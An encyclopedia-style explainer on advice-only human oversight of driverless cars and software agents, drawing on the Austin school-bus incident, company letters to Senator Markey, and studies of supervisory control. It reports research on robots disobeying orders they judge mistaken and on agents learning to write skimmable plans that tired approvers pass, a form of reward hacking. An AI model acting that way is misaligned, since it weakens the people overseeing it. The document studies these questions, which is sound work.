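# Advice-only human oversight of autonomous agents: does it give control or accountability?

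## Overseeing an agent by advice alone

In advice-only oversight, a person may give an autonomous system information, suggest a course of action or approve a step, but never carries out the step. It is used mainly with driverless cars and software agents. Driverless car companies employ remote assistants, who respond when a car encounters something unusual and requests help. Software agents use language models to browse the web, write code and run commands for a user, and they pause from time to time for the user's approval. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how much control this gives the person and who should be held responsible when the system makes a mistake.

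On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed, according to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

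The assistant, who was in another state, could not steer or brake the car. The car had stopped correctly without help, but it moved off, in violation of Texas law, after the assistant gave it mistaken advice.

### What an adviser can supply

An agent here is any machine system that chooses and carries out its own actions towards a goal. The adviser is the person who oversees it and can give it information or hints, or approve what it proposes.

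Informing an agent means supplying a fact, as the assistant in Novi was trying to do. Users of software agents do the same when they tell the agent something it could not have known. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, Anthropic found that missing technical context was the most common reason people interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code, accounting for 32% of interruptions.

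Much of the public detail about hints, or suggested courses of action, to vehicles comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states the usual limit, which is that the specialists who support Aurora's driverless trucks can offer information or advice but cannot drive. Samuel Wempe of Motional, a robotaxi company, gave a typical example of a hint. When traffic blocks a pick-up area, a remote staff member may suggest two lane changes in a row to get round it. For software, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a user who reads a research agent's plan and asks it to leave out the data analysis until the research questions are settled, after which the agent redrafts the plan.

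An approver decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility, another driverless operator, wrote that the company's remote staff approve driving choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. In Feng and colleagues' software example, an agent picks a format for its final report and asks the user to confirm it before writing.

Informing an agent is hard to separate from hinting at what it should do. In a 2024 account quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*, Waymo describes human help that ranges from marking lanes as closed, to asking for a particular lane, to proposing a whole path. Marking a lane as closed gives the car a fact, but on a two-lane road it also leaves the car only one way to go. In Austin, a factual answer seems to have worked as permission.

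### Remote assistance and remote driving

The engineering standards body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in a taxonomy called J3016. A revision added two distinct support functions, remote assistance and remote driving, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle in driverless operation, whereas in remote driving that person performs the driving task in real time. The driving task includes steering, braking and accelerating, as well as watching the road and responding to it.

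A manoeuvre that looks the same to an onlooker can count as either remote driving or remote assistance. A 2021 interview in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, illustrates the standard with a vehicle that needs to pass something in its way. If a person elsewhere drives it past, that is remote driving, and the vehicle counts as Level 3, where a human must take over when the system requests it. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle counts as Level 4, where nobody needs to stand ready to drive.

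British definitions limit the adviser's role more narrowly. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) defines remote assistance as event-driven and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. Its definition of remote driving includes merely monitoring the road from out of sight with a view to such an intervention. A company that wants its staff to count as assistants under these definitions has a reason to keep them from watching any one car too closely. The labels can also mislead. Proposed United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses "remote intervention" for cases where the vehicle needs support but still performs the entire driving task.

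Tesla deliberately lets its remote operators do more than advise. As a last resort, they may take direct control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, Karen Steakley of Tesla told Markey. Waymo has a narrower tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

### Three questions that sort an arrangement

Saying that someone advises an agent leaves out most of the arrangement. It also matters who starts the exchange, whether the agent must follow the advice, and what happens if no one responds.

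In driverless services, the vehicle nearly always starts the exchange with its human overseers. Christopher Nalevanko of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its staff can monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. The weakness of this arrangement is that a car may need help but not request it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) concluded from an incident in Austin that remote supervision has limits when the vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention. With software agents, either side may start the exchange. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reported that Claude pauses to ask clarifying questions more often than people interrupt it.

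A person's answer is binding when the system prevents the agent from acting against it. Usually only a refusal is binding, because approval permits an action without requiring it. A Motional car, for example, will still hold back from an approved plan if it detects something in its path. May Mobility's driving system must validate any suggestion from staff, and may reject, adjust or delay it. But remote assistance exists for scenes that exceed the vehicle's design capabilities, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, so the system that vets the advice may be the same one that could not interpret the scene.

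The table applies the three questions to five driving services and to one software design, the "approver-level" agent that Feng and colleagues describe.

| Arrangement | Who opens the exchange | Does the answer bind? | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | The car | No, the car can reject it | The car goes on deciding for itself; if it loses the link it can drive on to a safe place and pull over |
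| Aurora truck | The truck | No, the truck acts on it only if and when it can do so safely | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional robotaxi | The car, usually when stopped or very slow | No, the car checks again at the moment of action | The car stays in, or moves to, a safe stop; staff may go out to it |
| Zoox robotaxi | The car | No, the car decides whether and how to follow it | The car can pull over by itself |
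| Nuro vehicle | The vehicle | No, the vehicle overrides risky input | On total loss of connection, the vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Approver-level research agent | The agent, at a blocker or a consequential step | A refusal does | The agent holds back the report, but works around a missing access key |

The driving entries come from letters the companies wrote in reply to a senator worried about remote staff. The letters describe how the vehicles should behave but don't include a count of how often a vehicle rejected advice.

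The driving services hardly differ on the first two questions, but they do differ on what happens when nobody replies. A car that stops and waits stays where it is, so the adviser's silence has the same effect as a no. A car that keeps working on the problem while it waits can proceed without a reply. Ryan McNamara of Waymo wrote that Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers. The software agent does both within one task. It doesn't write a report without confirmation, but if the user supplies no key for an analysis tool, it changes the analysis and continues.

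### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers were classifying ways for people and machines to work together long before these services existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the sea floor, where diving is dangerous and no robot of the time could work unaided. They described a middle course called supervisory control, in which a person gives a task to a machine that has its own sensors and computer. The machine runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while the person monitors it and occasionally steps in to reprogram it or operate it directly. In one arm-control system from the same period at MIT, the operator could take back control of the arm by pulling on the control stick, or freeze it with a stop button. A person limited to giving advice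 may still monitor an agent and talk to it, but can no longer take control of it.

Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation. In the condensed version that most later writers use, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, either always (7), only if asked (8), or only if it decides to (9). At level 10 it decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

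Approval therefore sits at level 5 and veto at level 6. Engineers call these management by consent, where the machine waits for a yes, and management by exception, where it goes ahead unless someone objects. A distracted supervisor who doesn't respond delays the work at level 5 but lets everything through at level 6.

The Austin exchange has no clear place on this scale. The car asked the person a factual question, whereas at level 5 it would have proposed an action for approval and at level 10 it would have ignored the person. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) explains the misfit by going back to the original three-page table, which later writers had condensed. That table split each level into functions such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. Only the human could request options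 and only the computer could tell, but in Austin the car made the request and the human did the telling.

Reversing level 4, so that a person suggests one course to a machine that decides, describes a hint well enough but spoils the ranking, because a higher number would then mean that the person was doing more. Johnson and colleagues doubted the ranking anyway. They separated two senses of autonomy that a single scale combines: self-sufficiency, which is getting by without help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A robotaxi that calls for advice and may refuse it is low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness. They also noted that Sheridan and Verplank had meant the levels for "a single elemental decisive step". A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, some with approval and most without.

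A later refinement, which Johnson and colleagues also discuss, is more helpful. It divides automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An adviser can inform the agent's acquisition and analysis of information, influence its decision with hints, and give or withhold approval before it acts on that decision. Acting is the only stage in which the adviser has no role.

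### Roles for the users of software agents

Feng and colleagues base their scheme on what the user does. They take one agent with fixed abilities and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and vary only the user's role. An *operator* plans the work and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises on demand. A *collaborator* divides the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A *consultant* comments, states preferences and requests changes by message while the agent plans and carries out the work, and may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve, such as a login page or a consequential action that needs a signature. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

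Advice-only oversight covers the roles of consultant and approver, in which a person advises a machine. The older usage, in which the AI advises the person, is still current, so the reversal is easy to miss. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, sets the newer roles beside a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is the consultant and takes part only when a person invokes it. Risk managers have begun to use the newer roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them to grade agents that organisations build for themselves, and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank.

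The consultant role that Feng and colleagues describe is still only a loose match for advice-only oversight, because the consultant can also pause the agent at a given step. Their agent does what the consultant asks, though they leave open how it should handle a request that disrupts the rest of its plan. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, let their vehicles decline requests. "Consultant" therefore covers both people whose requests the agent always follows and people whose requests it only considers.

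A lower level of autonomy also does not always make an agent safer. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue on its own with one that needs a user's approval first. They argue that the two carry similar risks if the user only has to give a simple approval.

### Control and accountability

People who defend or attack these arrangements often use "oversight" to mean two things at once. One is control, meaning that the person's input changes what happens in the way the person intends. The other is accountability, meaning that someone can make a person or company explain what happened, answer for it and bear the consequences. Some theorists demand both under the name "meaningful human control", but in practice an arrangement can provide one without the other.

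To know whether an adviser controlled an agent, one must know what the agent would have done with a different answer or with none. The sequence of events suggests that the Austin car would have stayed still if the answer had been "Yes", but NTSB's preliminary account does not establish that. Feng and colleagues propose a test that makes part of this comparison. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds approvals, then fuller advice, until the agent succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs rather than how much control the adviser has, because an agent that needs no help might still change course on its adviser's advice.

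May Mobility's oversight gives control without much accountability. Its staff approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's normal behaviour, so their answers can change where a vehicle goes. Markey asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had caused or contributed to. DuPuis replied that the driving system, not the assistant, implements driving decisions, pointed to the federal database of reported incidents, and classed the specific information as confidential. Waymo also withheld its answer to that question, although it publishes the narratives of its collision reports. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from either company's letter how often bad advice has moved a car. Both companies do hold staff accountable internally. May Mobility may dismiss an assistant over repeated or severe errors, and Waymo withdraws the assistant's certification at once.

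Approval prompts in software can produce accountability without control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users now bear almost the entire burden of oversight, with virtually no means of doing it well. An agent generates steps faster than anyone can review them, and a user who also has a job to finish approves prompt after prompt with less and less attention. Suppose one of those prompts covers a command that deletes files the user's employer needed. The log will show that the user approved it, and the employer can demand an explanation, even though the user may never have had the information or the time to refuse.

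## The view that advice is enough

Most companies that run driverless vehicles say that their remote staff do not control the vehicles, and they present this as a strength of the design. They argue that a vehicle should have one driver, the onboard system, because it has the sensors and can react at once. Remote staff, they say, only need to add context when the system is unsure. The title of Waymo's public statement, *Advice, not control* (2026), summarizes this position.

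Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an earlier explainer, compared the arrangement to phoning a friend and added that the car does not rely solely on the answer. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the comparison, arguing that a quiz contestant who phones a friend gets information from a trusted source but still has to weigh it and is responsible for the final answer. The Autopian called the reaction to Waymo's remote staff alarmist but agreed that the way companies manage their cars deserves scrutiny.

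### From the car's request to the reply

The fullest account of the procedure is the letter that Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, sent to Senator Markey on 17 February 2026. McNamara says a car contacts remote assistance when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed on its own. Some requests are for a second opinion, and some have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean.

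Waymo's system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of request. Assistants' accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use. The most senior group, the Event Response Team, works entirely in the United States and deals with collisions, the police and towing. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and they do not handle the most complex emergencies.

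The assistant replies with information or advice, which may be as simple as the answer to a question or as complex as a path around an obstacle. McNamara did not describe the assistant's screen, but two other companies partly described theirs. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's system does, and see what it intends to do next. Motional's staff have access to the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

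The car keeps driving while the assistant reads the request, and it usually resolves the question without help. The average wait for advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission both ways and the time the assistant takes to review the request and answer.

If the advice does arrive in time, the car checks it against current conditions and may accept, delay or refuse it. In a filmed example that McNamara pointed to, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed merging again, and the car merged. Waymo tests every software release to check that the car refuses unsafe paths.

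The assistant then returns to a general pool, and the next request may come from a different car. If the connection gets very slow, assistants have instructions to escalate the problem, and a car that cannot keep a stable link looks for a safe place to pull over. If a whole centre fails, another takes over its work. After a collision, an alert should reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but the car pulls over whether or not anyone confirms the collision.

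Waymo also had the programme audited... by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, in 2025. 

The auditors spent several days at one of the centres, reviewed training and daily practice, and assessed whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They found that Waymo followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. Aurora, which also relies on remote assistance, led the effort to write the consortium's definitions. As McNamara describes it, the audit covered Waymo's processes, so it does not show how often the assistants' advice is right.

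### Seventy assistants and three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The cars drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, so the fleet drove about 340 miles for each hour an assistant worked. One person could not watch that much driving, which supports Waymo's statement that its assistants don't monitor the cars.

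The ratio is weaker evidence of how often the cars ask for help. If each request took ten seconds of an assistant's time, one person could answer 360 in an hour, or about one for every mile driven. An average also hides surges, such as the "concentrated spike" of requests that The Spokesman-Review reported during a power cut in San Francisco.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. McNamara argued that the raw number of requests does not matter for judging the driving system, because the car resolves most of them alone, and wrote that requests per mile have fallen significantly over time. Markey has since asked federal safety officials to investigate, Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

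Waymo's median one-way delay between car and assistant is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Even at the slower figure, a message and its reply spend only about half a second in transit. A car moving at 25 mph travels nearly 3 metres in the 250 milliseconds before the assistant sees an image. If the assistant's answer took five seconds to arrive, the car could have travelled 56 metres. Most of the delay comes from the person reading and deciding, which a faster network would not speed up.

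Markey had asked for average and worst-case delays, but Waymo supplied medians. McNamara also wrote that physical distance matters much less than network quality, since Waymo's American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the overseas delay, which is two-thirds longer, undermines this claim. The extra tenth of a second matters much less to someone who takes several seconds to answer a question than it would to someone steering a car.

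### How Aurora, May Mobility and Zoox differ

Aurora's trucks request help in some situations, such as an unusual road closure. Interiano likened the company's specialists to the dispatchers who support human truck drivers. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers actively monitor a flight from start to finish.

May Mobility's approvals come close to management by consent, except that the assistant can also suggest an alternative, which the vehicle checks before accepting. That assistant judges a specific plan, whereas a Waymo assistant might only answer a question about the scene and never learn what the car will do with the answer.

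Zoox's staff assess the scene or suggest a path. They can see the car's intended action, so they have a chance to spot a bad plan before it begins. Nalevanko, the company's general counsel, wrote that if a staff member's view is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

### Why the companies leave the driving to the vehicle

Much of the companies' case depends on timing. A remote person sees the road with a delay that the vehicle's own sensors don't have, so anyone steering remotely has to correct for movements that have already happened. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Motional told the office that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel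 from its vehicles to its staff, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Delays that long would be a serious objection to remote driving, but they do less harm when the vehicle can check the advice before using it.

Up-to-date information is only useful to a car that can interpret it. If a car has a current image of a police officer's gesture but can't interpret it, a person with a slightly older image may understand the scene better. The timing argument is therefore a good reason to let the car decide when to move, but a weaker reason to rely on its interpretation of the scene.

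The companies also argue that advice-only systems give an attacker less to exploit. Aurora's trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an intruder can drive one remotely. An intruder could still send false advice, and the truck would have to detect that it was unsafe.

The same ability to refuse is supposed to protect against honest mistakes. Suppose an assistant suggests an unsafe path once in 100 replies, and the car fails to detect one unsafe path in 100. If these failures were independent, only one reply in 10,000 would lead the car into danger. But cars request help in difficult scenes, so the failures are unlikely to be independent. Refusal works best when the suggested path runs into something the sensors can detect, such as a cyclist. It offers much less protection when the car has requested a fact it could not determine itself,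 as with the school bus in Austin, an incident that Markey's office cites against the companies' assurances.

Advice can also reduce the need for later advice. Wempe wrote that Motional can use the paths its staff have reviewed as training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, after improvements in how the cars change lanes and avoid objects. These are shares of all interactions, so they show that the cars now need help with different problems, but not how much less help they need overall.

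An advice-only design can cause delays when the car cannot use any of the advice. Motional may have to send someone out to the vehicle, and Tesla says it allows limited remote driving to avoid such waits.

### What the safety record can show

Supporters of the design can point to Waymo's safety record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (about 841 fewer) and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

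Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the 736 driverless-technology crashes in their final sample met that standard, including the doubtful cases. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver.

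| Type of crash | Analysis | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Reportable, with a non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

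The difference varied by city. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than people did in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its cars crashed 3% more often. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

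Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate does not show that the cars drive as well as a careful person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to be hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

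Waymo's crash record limits how much harm bad advice from its assistants can have done. Its rate implies about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. Even if bad advice contributed to all of them, the total is still less than a fifth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers.

The record does not show that the advice makes the cars safer. Waymo partly credits remote assistance for its ability to expand safely, but testing that would require comparing its cars with similar cars that received no advice or had remote drivers. McNamara also wrote that requests for assistance are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time, which the car does on its own. If so, a low crash rate is mainly evidence of how well the car drives. It would be weak evidence about whether an assistant's answer was correct, especially if the car was stopped or moving slowly when it requested assistance.

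Researchers cannot use the operator field in federal crash data to identify crashes in which a Waymo car had received remote advice. Teoh and colleagues found that the field has a single category for remote staff, which does not distinguish assistance from driving. In their sample, every crash in that category involved Cruise, a former rival of Waymo. The database listed the driverless Waymo crashes as having no operator, although Waymo uses remote assistance. Crash data also omit mistakes that do not cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus.

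The most direct evidence on the question comes from Motional, which told Markey that remote assistance had not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss. But Markey's office notes that Motional's vehicles typically have a human supervisor on board, so its record is less informative about what happens when advice is the only human input.

### When an imperfect person gives the orders

There is also a theoretical case for letting a machine depart from a person's instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person supervising a robot. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the order.

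Every action in the model has features, such as speed or cost. The person's preferences are a set of weights θ on those features, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features. The person tends to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's true value to the person and β measures how erratic the person is. When β is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, the orders are nearly random.

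A blindly obedient robot carries out each order. The alternative is a robot that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. It estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. Computer scientists call this estimation inverse reinforcement learning.

As a simplified example, suppose the owner of a coffee machine always wants mild coffee but presses the button for strong one time in five. A machine that follows every order makes the right coffee 80% of the time. A second machine starts by treating both preferences as equally likely and is given the rate at which people press the wrong button. Each order for mild multiplies the odds that the owner prefers mild by four, and each order for strong divides them by four. After nine orders for mild and one for strong, the odds are 4 to the power of 8, or about 65,000 to 1. The second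 machine will make mild coffee whatever the next order is, and it will almost always be right.

Milli and colleagues measure the benefit as the "autonomy advantage", the extra value that the robot is expected to produce compared with following the order:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

The robot can gain an advantage over an obedient one only by sometimes disobeying. A robot that acts on the average of its beliefs about θ, given the evidence, can provably expect to do at least as well as an obedient one. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational, in which case the best policy is to obey every time. As the robot learns, it comes closer to following only the orders that are best for the person. If the person is more erratic, the robot can gain more in the long run, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative. The proofs use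 a simplified setting in which one step does not affect the next.

These results depend on the robot having a correct model of what the person might want. Suppose the coffee machine's owner never presses the wrong button and orders strong coffee only when working late. If the machine's model doesn't include whether the owner is working late, it will treat those orders as mistakes and serve mild coffee, while an obedient machine would get every order right. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that when the robot's model lacked features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and the autonomy advantage could become negative. Irrelevant extra features did less damage, since they made the robot more obedient and it still gained the full advantage eventually.

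Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys every order during a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been its first. If the robot uses the weights that make the order most probable, a sound model should nearly always pass this test. If the model often fails, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

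The model supports the companies' general idea that a machine can do better by weighing human input than by just following it. However, the robot in the model can see its surroundings perfectly and is unsure only of what the person wants. A robotaxi usually has the opposite problem, since it has a destination but is unsure what is happening on the road. It could still treat an assistant's answer as evidence, weighted by how often assistants are wrong, but the proofs do not cover that case.

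The companies also say that their vehicles refuse advice mainly when it seems unsafe, whereas the robot in the model overrides any order it thinks it can improve on. This brings the vehicles closer to the cautious policy that Milli and colleagues recommend, but a vehicle with an incomplete model can still refuse good advice. For example, an assistant might see a road worker waving traffic across a solid line and advise the car to cross it. If the car's software treats crossing the line as unsafe and cannot represent the worker's permission, the car will refuse.

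## The view that advice is control in name only

Critics of advice-only oversight argue that the person is called an overseer but has little effect on what the machine does. Much of their case predates driverless cars and software agents and comes from industrial plants, where engineers automated a process and kept a person in the control room in case something went wrong.

### Why supervision gets harder as machines improve

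*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers who automate a job leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, plus the task of watching the machine. Both require skills that the operator used to maintain by doing the job. An experienced operator can change a plant's output in a few smooth moves, but after a long period of only watching may overshoot and correct like a novice, so that the output swings around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The automated plants of the time still benefited from the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

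An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly during a fault has had no such preparation.

Experiments have also shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

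Even an alert operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer works faster and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a poor standard for assessing it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get little practice.

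Remote assistance avoids some of these problems. Waymo's assistants do not drive the cars, so losing their steering skill does no harm, and they answer requests instead of watching for trouble. But they still join each scene partway through and have only seconds to understand it. Someone who approves a coding agent's actions is more like the control room operator, because they used to write the code and now mostly watch.

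Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to software agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who approves an agent's steps has to judge each one as an expert would, while keeping track of the plan and everything the agent has already done. Current interfaces give little help with this, so users take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts give users less practice in the careful reasoning that difficult cases require, so over time they get worse at spotting errors.

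Training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, but a tired user may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can teach the agent to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which the next user is less likely to check closely. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

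They describe this training loop only as a possibility. There is more evidence that people over-rely on AI and lose skills, but some of it is preliminary or comes from other tasks. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, a task quite different from supervising an agent.

### Rules that assume a capable overseer

Many governments let officials use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

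An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Rules that rely on discretion assume that officials will overrule the algorithm when it is wrong, but Green found that most research shows people are bad at recognizing its errors. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which has inflated detention rates. None of the policies that call for meaningful human input defines it. Some recommend explaining the algorithm's output to the person, but explanations can increase people's trust in recommendations that are wrong.

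Some evidence is positive. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult the score as long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score never changes a sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

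Human oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff, whom some scholars call a "moral crumple zone". For example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a "sloppy" investigation and said that the detective and commanding officer had since faced discipline.

Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the planned form of human oversight. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. He does not want governments simply to remove the human overseers.

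These policies concern officials who decide with a machine's advice, whereas a remote assistant advises a machine that decides. The argument applies more directly to approval prompts in software, where a person has the last word on what a machine proposes. It fits robotaxis less well, because robotaxi companies do not usually defend their cars by saying a person can overrule them.

### The right to decide and effective control

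A person can also lose control of a decision without being tired, biased or badly trained. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

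In their model, a subordinate looks for projects and recommends one to a manager, who has the right to choose. The manager's favourite project would earn the manager a profit of B. The subordinate's favourite would earn the manager αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher when their interests are closer. Doing nothing earns zero, and some projects are bad enough that neither person would pick a project blindly. The subordinate learns what the projects are worth with probability e. The manager learns this with probability E, which depends on the manager's effort.

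An informed manager chooses the best project. An uninformed manager can approve the subordinate's recommendation, which is worth αB on average, or refuse it and get nothing. Approving is the better choice, so a poorly informed manager "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal. If g(E) is the cost of the manager's effort, the manager's expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The manager should keep investigating until the extra effort costs as much as it is worth:

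(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side is the benefit of being informed. If B is $100, α is 0.5 and e is 0.8, being informed is worth $60 to the manager. If α and e both rise to 0.9, it is worth only $19. A manager should therefore investigate less as a subordinate becomes more competent and trustworthy, and the subordinate gains real authority even though the manager keeps the right to decide. Managers who are overloaded or short of time also investigate less, so they approve many projects that are not the best available.

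A user who approves a software agent's actions is in a position similar to the manager's. The user can refuse any step, but the agent has processed files that the user often hasn't read. With a robotaxi the roles are reversed, because the car has the right to decide but may lack the information. The car in Austin could have rejected the assistant's answer about the school bus but seems to have relied on it. If so, the assistant had some real authority but no formal authority, which is a problem for the claim that advisers control nothing.

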